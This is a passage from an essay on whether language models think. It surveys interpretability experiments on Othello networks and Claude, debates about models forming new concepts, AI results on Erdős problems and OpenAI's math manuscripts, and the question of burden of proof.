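This shows that the network's activity contains information about the board, but not that the network uses it. Because the moves were the input, the activity must contain some trace of them, and a probe that learned the rules of Othello during its own training could work out the board from that trace. The probe, not the network, would then be computing the board. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on an untrained network that receives the same moves. Even information that is in the network may have no effect, just as a tree's rings carry information about its age that the tree doesn't use.

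An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. In Goldstein and Levinstein's simplified version, the first number in the vector for a square is 1 if the square is black, 0 if it is empty and −1 if it is white. Suppose part of a row reads black, white, empty, and black is to move. Black can play on the empty square, because that traps the white disc. We change the white square's number from −1 to 1 and let the remaining layers run. If the network uses this number to keep track of the board, it should predict the move with much lower probability, since there is nothing left to trap (assuming no other line makes the move legal). If it relies on the list of moves, it should still predict the move, because the list hasn't changed.

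Li and colleagues found that the network's predictions followed the edited board even for positions that no legal game can reach, so the network can't have copied its answers from games in the training data. They also trained a network only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, and it did just as well on games that began with the fourth.

### From Dallas to Austin

The Othello network is tiny compared with a commercial chatbot and deals with only one subject. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from their own company, Anthropic. They broke its activity into features, patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it". They then traced which features strengthened or weakened others on the way to an answer, a chain of influence that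 researchers call a circuit.

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the main path of the circuit, features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas, which combined with features for state capitals to favour "Austin". A weaker direct link from Dallas to Austin also contributed. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas. The answer therefore depended on the state the model had worked out, and not only on how often "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" occur close together in text.

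The same study found that when the model wrote rhyming verse, features for possible rhyme words became active before it began the line that would end with one of them. A system that writes one token at a time can therefore prepare for a word that comes much later.

The results on addition are less favourable. To add 36 and 59, the model used two parallel paths. One estimated that the total was in the low nineties, and the other worked out from the 6 and the 9 that it must end in 5. Together they give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. It had apparently learned to explain addition by a different method from the one it uses. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) compares this with people, who also make up accounts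 of their own mental processes. Like an unfaithful chain of thought, the explanation is poor evidence about the model's procedure. The circuit is better evidence, and it shows the model combining partial rules rather than recalling a stored sum or using the school method.

### From a spider to an ant

The fullest study of a middle step so far comes from the same company. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states that a model could put into words, whether or not it does. They mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their tool was a matrix for each layer that they call the Jacobian lens:

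$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}.$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector for token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's vector for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first vector would change the second. The average covers many tokens in a thousand prompts. Multiplying a vector by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the vector generally makes the model more likely to output, now or later.

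One of the prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answered "8". In the middle layers, the lens picked out "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then measured how much of the activity lay in the direction for "spider" and how much in the direction for "ant", swapped the two amounts, and changed nothing else. The later layers ran as usual on the altered activity, and the model's top answer became "6".

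With "ant" in place of "spider", the model gave the number of legs an ant has, even though ants don't spin webs. This means that the later layers took whichever animal they received and found its number of legs. If the model had only stored the answer to a familiar question, the swap should have made no difference or produced nonsense. Block's lookup table has no intermediate step where such a swap could be made.

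However, the direction for "spider" might contain a little of "8", and the direction for "ant" a little of "6", in which case the experiment would have swapped the answers directly. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the middle concept with swaps of the answer at different layers. If swapping the middle concept worked only because it also swapped the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The swap of the middle concept took effect about 17% earlier.

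The researchers repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, choosing the replacement concept at random from the same category. After the swap, the answer that fit the new concept came first in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Luck can't explain these rates, because a random disturbance would rarely produce that particular answer.

Longer chains leave similar traces. When Opus 4.5 had to evaluate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 immediately, the lens picked out 21, then 42 at a deeper layer, and finally 49. The model wrote down neither 21 nor 42, the intermediate results, but they appeared in the order the calculation requires. In a rhyming couplet, the model planned to end with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Replacing the planned "fight" with "light" before the model wrote the line changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme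 had also determined the word before it.

These experiments don't show whether each step is an inference or an association. "Webs" could bring up "spider", and "spider" together with "legs" could bring up "8", with no grasp that one thing supports another. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, who think models may only associate, could accept every result about the spider. Problems whose conclusions follow from stated premises are more relevant. *How Transformers Solve Propositional Logic Problems* (2024) studies how two open models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, solve such problems. Its experiments test whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for the right answer, and the paper reports evidence of both. The two models used surprisingly similar strategies, which the paper describes as human-like.

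### One state, many uses

If a state stands for France, a model should be able to use it for more than one purpose. Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap, from France to China, in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model gave China's instead. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap made the correct new answer the model's top answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens may fail to find the states the model uses for them.

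Gurnee and colleagues compare these states to a global workspace. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the brain run separately, and a small amount of information becomes available to all of them at once. The theory is about conscious access in people, but the comparison concerns only what the states do. In the paper's measurements, the workspace accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in a layer's activity.

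They also found cases in which the same information was present but had no effect on the task. When they gave the model a passage in Spanish, the lens picked out "Spanish" whatever the task was. After they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model identified the passage's language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Reading off the word "Spanish" would not have been enough to show which tasks depended on it.

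Another experiment distinguished more precisely between information present in the network and information the network uses. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a probe for the middle concept without using the lens, then split the direction it found into a part inside the workspace and a part outside. The inside part accounted for about 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time. Swapping the outside part did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers also kept the workspace from changing in response. So most of what the probe detected had little influence on the answer except through the workspace.

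Suppressing the most active parts of the workspace lowered accuracy to near zero on two-step questions, but barely lowered it on multiple-choice tests or on judging whether a text was positive or negative. Accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working. This fits the idea that written steps can hold intermediate results that the network would otherwise have to hold internally.

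Because Anthropic was studying its own models, checks by outsiders are valuable. Nanda, who leads a similar team at Google DeepMind, published a commentary and replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model. Dehaene and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the workspace theory, find the likeness striking but list differences, including that the model has almost none of the feedback loops that sustain activity in a brain.

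### Whether the states are about the world

The working definition of thinking requires states with content, and so far we have assumed that a state which behaves as if it stood for France does stand for France. Goldstein and Levinstein defend this assumption by reviewing what philosophers have required of a representation. It should carry information about what it represents, which probes can test, and it should affect behaviour, which interventions can test. Some philosophers also require that its effects resemble ordinary reasoning, that relations among representations mirror relations among the things they represent, or that something like natural selection favoured the representations because they tracked those things.

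As evidence for mirroring, they cite an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who showed GPT-3 grids of zeros with a single 1 and told it which direction the 1 lay in. After examples that used only north and east, GPT-3 could answer questions about south and west. It also succeeded when the researchers rotated the grids so that the usual answers no longer applied. This experiment tested only the model's behaviour. Gurnee and Tegmark examined the internal activity of Llama 2 and found that they could use probes to read off where cities are and when events took place. But a probe alone doesn't show that the model uses that information.

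Training selects for states that improve prediction, and states can do this by keeping track of the world. Unlike mutations, the adjustments made in training aren't random, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters.

The experiments also bear on Stoljar and Zhang's argument that ChatGPT's evidence is all about tokens. The Othello network received only tokens, yet a state that matched the board governed its moves. Similarly, swapping the state for "France" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent, which are facts about a country, whereas a state about the mere word should affect things like spelling.

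A sceptic can still object that structure doesn't settle what a state refers to. For example, the squares of an Othello board have the same relations to one another in the board's mirror image, so those relations alone don't show which of the two a model represents. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that shared structure isn't enough on its own and would combine it with the other requirements. One of those could be a causal connection, since people who had met cats wrote the texts that shaped the model's states about cats.

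They are more cautious about beliefs and desires, which they think also require stable dispositions to act. They think the most serious problem is that small changes to a prompt can make a model behave very differently, and they leave the question open.

### Four standards for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein suggest four criteria for judging whether a model's internal state is at least like a belief. The state should be accurate on subjects where we expect the model to do well. It should be coherent, so that if the model represents a claim as true, it represents the claim's denial as false. It should be uniform, meaning that the model encodes truth in the same way across subjects. Finally, the model should use the state to produce its output.

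The Othello network's internal representation of the board is accurate, with about one wrong square per position. Editing this representation changes the network's moves, which is good evidence that the network uses it.

Coherence is harder to judge. The probes had to choose one label for each square, so the fact that they never labelled a square both black and white isn't evidence of coherence. A better test compares different sequences of moves that lead to the same position. A coherent network should allow the same next moves after each sequence. Vafa and colleagues built tests on this idea and found that networks that scored well on earlier tests varied in how coherent their internal models were. One network trained on taxi routes in New York gave good directions, but the map that best fitted those directions contained streets that don't exist.

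The original probes were slightly misleading about uniformity. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later found that the network mainly encodes discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. This encoding stays the same throughout a game, and a simpler probe can read it. But the network has only one subject, so nobody can say whether it would encode truth uniformly across several. The France experiment comes a little closer to testing that, with good results for countries and poor ones for numbers.

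The network's representation of the Othello board is therefore belief-like in a limited sense. It is mostly accurate and guides the network's moves, but it covers only the 64 squares.

### Partial explanations and borrowed structure

The most obvious complaint about this research is that it has explained little. The circuit researchers estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In the 2026 study, the swaps failed on three in ten two-step questions even with the better models. The lens can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token, and some of its readings make no sense.

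A few well-tested examples are enough to refute the claim that language models never go through a middle step. The same examples only weakly support the claim that models usually reason, because the researchers chose questions that seemed to need a middle step. Anthropic itself says that the workspace plays no part in most of what the model does, including speaking fluently, recalling simple facts and using correct grammar.

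The tools may also create the structure that researchers think they have discovered. A method that breaks activity into thousands of patterns will produce some that look meaningful, and a person then chooses the labels. In 2025 Heap and colleagues applied one such method to transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. By a standard automated measure, the patterns it found were about as interpretable as those from trained models.

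That result is a good reason to distrust labels on their own, but it doesn't explain why the interventions worked. The researchers predicted that replacing the spider with an ant would change the answer to 6, and the prediction would have failed if they had merely read the label into the activity. The Othello probes also show that a tool can give a partly wrong picture of how a network encodes something and still help researchers find something real. A large edit could still push the network into a state it would never reach by itself, so the result may not reflect how it normally works. The checks on timing and on activity outside the workspace reduce this risk but don't remove it.

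### Rules of thumb and thermostats

A collection of narrow rules can also look like a model of the world. Some researchers think the Othello network chooses its moves with thousands of small rules. One might be that black can play at A4 if A4 is empty, B4 is white and C4 is black. The network would then contain no general principle about trapping discs.

Goldstein and Levinstein accept that findings like this may make the network less like a mind. But the rule about A4 applies to what is on the squares, so the network has to work out the board before it can use the rule. Evidence for the rules is therefore compatible with evidence for the board. Claude's addition also uses narrow methods, an estimate of the size and a rule for the last digit, but together they can give the right total for sums that the model has never seen. People also rely on narrow rules when they do long multiplication,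 which depends on memorised tables. The objection is stronger when the rules fail to fit together, as with the nonexistent streets. Researchers have to find out case by case whether a network has a general method or a patchwork, and the clock-arithmetic network shows that both can occur in one network at different times.

Finally, simple devices have internal states too. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room warms and switches off the heating. The strip's bend carries information about the temperature and controls the heating. If carrying information and having an effect were enough for thinking, thermostats would think.

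Goldstein and Levinstein reply that systems can meet the requirements for representation to different degrees, and that language models meet them to a much higher degree than robot vacuum cleaners do. The strip in the thermostat does one job, and no other part of the device combines its state with anything else to produce a further result. In Claude, one state for France can lead to a capital, a language or a continent, depending on the question, and 21 can become 42 and then 49. These examples are much closer to transforming contentful states to reach a conclusion, as the working definition requires. But a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a flat and plans a route round the furniture also does a little of this. Anyone who accepts the working definition should probably allow that such a machine thinks to a very small extent, or add a requirement and say how we could test a language model for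 it.

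## New concepts and open problems as a test

Replacing the concept "spider" with "ant" inside Claude shows that the model combines facts it has learned. Some sceptics accept this and most benchmark scores, but argue that answering known kinds of question is not the hard part of thinking. They want to see a model come up with new ideas.

tsvibt, the LessWrong writer who defends the use of unclear concepts, has described this demand in some detail. In a discussion thread from 2023, he said he was looking for deep understanding. A model that had it would find new analogies for an idea and new instances of it. It would reshape the idea when someone gave it facts that the idea had to fit, and would work out what new evidence implied.

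For example, a child who thinks of multiplication as repeated addition can make sense of 3 × 4 but not of ½ × ½, because you can't add something half a time. If you tell her the answer is ¼, she may start to think of multiplication as finding the area of a rectangle, which covers both cases. A language model can also explain multiplication as area, but that explanation is common in textbooks, so it is poor evidence that the model reshaped a concept.

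tsvibt's standard for a really alarming model is that it makes new concepts about as good as a human scientist's, and about as often, in a field that needs them. He would also be amazed if a model had been the first to come up with one of the standard notions of curvature. He roughly agreed with a commenter's version of his prediction, which was that for three years no language model would produce a new concept that got substantial adoption. The commenter suggested use by more than 10% of people in a field, or a widely cited paper. The three years ended in the summer of 2026.

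### Physics without angular momentum

tsvibt proposed training a model on text that covers ordinary momentum and rotation but never mentions angular momentum or its mathematics. Angular momentum is the quantity that stays the same when a spinning skater pulls in her arms and speeds up. Researchers would then give the model some examples and time to think, and ask it questions about angular momentum. tsvibt said correct answers would surprise and impress him. He would be less impressed by a model that worked out the category "red and smaller than a microwave" from a list of objects, since that only combines ideas the model already has.

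Another commenter thought a reasoning model would probably pass, because it would notice that the same quantity kept turning up in different problems. The Earth's orbit shows how easy that can be. At its closest to the Sun, the Earth is 147.1 million km away and moves at 30.29 km/s. At its farthest, it is 152.1 million km away and moves at 29.29 km/s. Multiplying distance by speed gives about 4,456 at the closest point and 4,455 at the farthest. A short program that tried simple combinations of the two numbers would soon find that their product hardly changes. But a model could find that product without recognizing that the same concept, angular momentum, also explains gyroscopes, or that physicists connect it with the fact that the laws of physics are the same in every direction.

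tsvibt then admitted that his example was underspecified and confused, and that he wouldn't be very surprised if a model did what the commenter described. He had looked into the history and found that people worked on angular momentum in detail long before anyone explicitly developed the cross product, the operation that textbooks now use to define it. So it isn't clear whether the experimenters should remove the cross product too. The same problem arises with Kepler's law that a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, which is the conservation of angular momentum in other words. tsvibt concluded that new concepts are big and "smeared out" over their history.

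The experiment could still be useful if researchers removed more and more related material and recorded when the model stopped recovering the concept. Another version, raised later in the thread, would require a model to solve competition problems after training on no human mathematics beyond the rules of formal logic. tsvibt said success would be astonishing and would probably require the model to invent interesting mathematical concepts.

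He also changed his prediction a little after an exchange with a reader, Jude Stiel. He said models might plausibly form some concepts of their own in an impoverished or partial way, and that a few of these might be new. He would still be surprised if they formed many concepts as interesting and useful to people as the ones people make.

### Originating an idea and copying it

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a dialogue with Abram Demski, tsvibt distinguishes having an idea "originarily" from copying it. You have an idea originarily if your grasp of it starts with you, even if someone else had it first. He thinks children, unlike language models, mostly learn what a chair is this way and attach the word "chair" afterwards.

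Demski replies that models are slightly creative. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed computer function, and the model could sometimes write the function's code. He expects this ability to improve as models grow and developers work on it. tsvibt answers that the experiment only shows a model attaching a name to something it already had. That objection is fair for a simple function such as 2x + 1, which any model has seen many times, but a more unusual function would be a better test.

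Demski agreed that the models he had used did badly on new questions. They explained category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, without mistakes, but made basic errors when he asked them to apply it in an unfamiliar way. Their proofs of new theorems looked plausible but usually contained a logical error, often assuming what they were meant to prove. Demski suspected that training had pushed the models too far toward giving people what they asked for. If so, better training might fix the problem without giving the models any new kind of creativity.

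tsvibt's distinction concerns where an idea came from, which we often can't tell from the idea itself. A new idea must have started with someone, but a model that produces a known idea might have worked it out or read it. Unsolved problems are useful here because there is no published solution to copy.

### Sixty-eight open problems

An open problem only works as a test if it is unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who lists Erdős's problems on a website, marks a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution, and he had missed these papers.

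Companies also tend to announce successes without saying how many problems their models failed to solve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, therefore set up a test with fixed conditions. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems then open on his site. He judged that a solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person produced it. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe the procedure in *FrontierMath Erdős*. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The model has mathematical software and an offline library of papers, but no human guidance or internet access. It gets one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours to work.

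GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but that attempt cost $405, so it didn't count.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the conjectures at least once:

| Problem | Subject | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
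|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Colouring graphs that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums of two numbers | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside graphs with many edges | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many edges a graph can have without containing a given smaller graph | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

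Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all these attempts at over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. All 172 attempts on the other 63 conjectures failed, and most of those conjectures had between two and five attempts.

This is the best evidence that a language model with tools can solve open problems by itself. People chose the problems and built the scaffold, but they didn't guide the search. The scaffold can't have supplied the solutions, because four other models used it and solved nothing. Lean can't have supplied them either, because it only checks proofs. Luck doesn't explain ten successes in ten attempts on problems 74 and 126.

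The low score may also understate Astra's mathematical ability, because the model had to write its proofs in Lean. An earlier 18-page AI-generated proof took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because Lean's standard library lacked a result the proof relied on.

By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

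### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that most of the results came from one fixed procedure. These results took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The exceptions included a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, and people edited the write-up of that result for readability.

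OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who says people should treat this as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results. The company didn't publish the prompts, so outsiders can't check whether they contained hints.

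OpenAI also chose which results to publish, releasing those it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this isn't a success rate, since one problem can lead to several results and the company may have left out correct but minor ones. This selection doesn't affect whether a proof is valid, but it makes it hard to tell how often the model succeeds.

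The company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised another 14 to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

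At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He worries most about the results without Lean proofs. It would therefore be a mistake to count all 372 groups of results as solved, or to dismiss them all because OpenAI withdrew three papers.

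A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In September the same model produced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code and the paper don't match. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs.

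OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One is a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists, two of whom helped propose the hypothesis in 1999, are coordinating checks of the disproof. OpenAI is withholding another result, a 1,147-page proof in quantum physics, while a committee of physicists examines it, so outsiders cannot yet use it as evidence.

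### New proofs and borrowed ideas

A model can solve an open problem without having an important new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a small change to existing methods that everybody had missed may solve even a famous problem, and that experts may need time to tell whether this has happened.

Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. One such set is {1, 2, 4, 8}. Another is {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős believed there was a limit to such savings. He conjectured that if a set of this kind has $n$ numbers, its largest number $N$ must satisfy

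$$N \ge c \cdot 2^n$$

for some fixed $c$ greater than zero. The problem dates from 1931, when he was 18. The best examples known before 2026 had $N$ at about $0.22 \times 2^n$. Astra proved that the 0.22 can be replaced by any positive number, however small, if the set is large enough, so no such $c$ exists.

Its proof builds the sets from a sequence of matrices. While trying to understand it, Bloom restated it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found the argument more natural in that form. The model found a proof that people had missed for decades, but a person supplied the description that may help others use it. Neither needed to invent a new concept, since lattices are already familiar.

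Repeated solutions to the same problem give some idea of how the model searches. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. The model was therefore not just retrieving one hidden solution each time.

The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture is a better candidate for a new idea. The conjecture was that the number of pairs exactly one unit apart among $n$ points in a plane grows only slightly faster than $n$. An internal OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026. The disproof used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and Quanta Magazine reports that people used related techniques to solve other important problems within days. OpenAI makes a similar claim in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer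 science*, but other people's use of the technique is stronger evidence of its value than the company's opinion.

Some other results look more like borrowing. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results OpenAI announced in August used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. The company had said there had been no progress on the main results for at least ten years. The origin of the Navier–Stokes solution is also disputed. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians who were working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. A Lean proof can't settle who thought of an argument, because it shows only that the argument is valid.

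Mathematicians use other people's ideas in nearly every paper, so a model that does the same may still be reasoning. These cases weaken the claim that a model originated an idea, but combining known ideas in a new and valid way is still more than retrieval.

### Research without an automatic check

In September 2026 Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If those findings already pointed to the discovery, Claude may have done little more than state it. Checking this would require comparing the group's messages with Claude's first statement of the idea and, ideally, running the same model again without the group's findings.

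For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on the questions from two unpublished papers and asked the original researchers to judge the results. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two cases are too few for a general conclusion, and researchers may prefer their own approach to a question.

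The contrast with the Erdős problems fits tsvibt's claim that developers train models on short, clear tasks with measurable results. A model can use Lean to check that it has finished a proof. In open-ended research, the model has to judge for itself whether a result is worth having, which is closer to the skill needed to pick a useful definition from a long computer-generated list.

### Concepts that other people use

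tsvibt can accept most of the mathematical results of 2026 without giving up his view. He expects AI to do very impressive work on what he calls the "algebraic" parts of mathematics, and doubts its ability to build up new concepts and then work with them. He admits that he can't reliably tell in advance how much of either a particular problem needs. No single solved problem would therefore refute him, but a steady supply of useful new concepts would.

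The unit distance disproof comes closest so far, but it mainly spread a new use of existing mathematics. A widely cited paper might be enough to falsify the commenter's three-year prediction if we take the wording literally. But the prediction was about new concepts, and read that way, it seems to have held.

The manuscripts may contain useful concepts that nobody has noticed yet. Some are so badly written that experts can't follow them, and even good ideas can take a long time to spread. Évariste Galois died in 1832, but his work on what we now call groups wasn't published until 1846, and most mathematicians took it up only decades later. So a few months without adoption is weak evidence that a model has produced nothing worth adopting.

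Finding good questions is part of the same skill, and Adamczewski and Bloom say their benchmark doesn't measure it. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of its own problems, because they doubt that anyone at the company would have thought of them. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, it would matter how many questions the model proposed and who picked the good ones.

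Very few people introduce a concept that a whole field adopts, so a model's failure to do so can't show that it doesn't think. tsvibt would answer that every child originates concepts, including ones that are new only to the child. But then a model should also get credit for working out a well-known concept without copying it. A better version of the angular momentum experiment could test for that ability more directly than new theorems can.

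## Who bears the burden of proof

Sceptics and enthusiasts about whether language models think can each claim that the burden of proof lies with the other side, by saying that the other side hasn't proved its case. But "burden of proof" can refer to whose turn it is to argue in a debate, which hypothesis is more probable before new evidence comes in, or which mistake would do more harm.

In a criminal trial, the side with the more probable hypothesis can still bear the burden of proof. The prosecution has to argue first because it brought the charge. If nine in ten defendants in a court are guilty, guilt is more probable than innocence before any witness speaks. But the jury must acquit if it has a reasonable doubt, and the usual justification is that punishing an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go.

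If a company announces that its language model can reason about unfamiliar drug interactions, the company should argue first because it made the claim. If careful tests have confirmed nine of the last ten claims of this kind, the new claim is probably true. A hospital may still want much more evidence before it relies on the model, since a model that only recalls familiar cases could harm patients.

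We can put a number on how much the hospital should ask for. Let $F$ be the harm from relying on a model that doesn't reason, and $M$ the harm from dismissing one that does. If $p$ is the probability that the model reasons, it is better to treat it as a reasoner when

$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}.$$

If $F$ is nine times $M$ for the hospital, $p$ has to be above 0.9 before the hospital should act as if the model can reason. Suppose a security team wants to know whether the model could work out a new way into its network. For this team, underestimating the model is the worse mistake, and if $M$ is four times $F$, $p$ only has to be above 0.2. If both put $p$ at 0.5, the security team should act as if the model can reason and the hospital should act as if it can't. This difference comes from the harm each mistake would do, which gives neither of them a reason to change its estimate of $p$.

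### Reasons to start with doubt

In 1894 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's canon, that we should never explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him learn to do this. Tony used to push his head between the railings in various places, happened to lift the latch one day, and took about three weeks to learn to go straight to the right spot. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have concluded that the dog understood latches.

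Morgan's canon is hard to apply to language models, even though we know how they learned, because it requires a ranking of processes from lower to higher. Morgan based his ranking on the order in which he thought minds develop, and we have no such ranking for neural networks. A network would need enormous storage to memorise the products of ten-digit numbers but far less to store a procedure for multiplying them, so it isn't obvious which explanation counts as lower.

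Morgan didn't base his canon on simplicity. He pointed out that the simplest explanation of what an animal does is often that it thinks as we do. He later added that the canon lets us explain behavior by a higher mental process if we have independent evidence that the animal is capable of it. With that addition, the canon is close to the ordinary rule that claims need evidence. For a language model, experiments on its internal workings could supply that evidence.

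A second reason for doubt is that people see minds very easily. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film in which two triangles and a circle moved around a box. In one group of 34, all but one described the shapes as living things, usually people. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist. His secretary had watched him build it, yet she asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it. The tendency to credit simple machines with thought became known as the ELIZA effect.

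A third reason is that training on human text makes human-sounding output likely whether or not a model thinks. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), tsvibt calls the result a "broken inference". If a person talks sensibly about category theory, you can infer that they would recognise the same structures in a new setting and could say what happens when you add or remove a property. He thinks you can't infer this about a language model, because developers optimise models for short, easily scored tasks, which leave out many of the best signs of understanding.

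All of this lowers the value of certain evidence, but it doesn't make thinking less probable. Suppose a chatbot gives you the impression of understanding you 95% of the time if it thinks and 90% of the time if it doesn't. If you started with a probability of 0.2 that it thinks, the impression should raise this only slightly, to 0.21, but it gives you no reason to go below 0.2. The Eliza effect also has little bearing on experiments such as the one in which researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside Claude, because the model's answer changed from 8 to 6 regardless of anyone's impression of it.

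### Reasons to start with credit

Turing considered the objection that a machine can't think unless it has feelings about what it writes. He replied that, taken strictly, this means the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the same goes for another person. Instead of arguing about this, people usually adopt what he called "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He expected most critics to give up the objection rather than doubt one another's minds. His point was about applying the same standard to people and machines, and he didn't offer it as evidence that any machine thinks.

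*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) quotes a similar argument from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Harnad argues that if you had exchanged letters with a pen-pal all your life, you wouldn't need to see them to infer that they had a mind. He concludes that if a machine could correspond with you in the same way, it would be arbitrary to deny that it had a mind merely because it is a machine.

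But we have more than politeness to go on with other people. You know that you think, and that they have brains like yours and learned to talk much as you did. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that we have less to go on with a chatbot. The pen-pal example also depends on the inference that tsvibt considers broken. A person's letters are good evidence of a mind because people can't write them without thinking, but whether a language model can is the very question in dispute.

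The primatologist Frans de Waal made a related complaint about research on animals. In the 1990s he coined "anthropodenial" for refusing in advance to accept that animals have human-like mental features. He argued that if two related species act alike in similar circumstances, the simplest view is that they have similar motives. When a chimpanzee comforts another that has just lost a fight, it would be odd if evolution had given this apparent sympathy a completely different cause from human sympathy.

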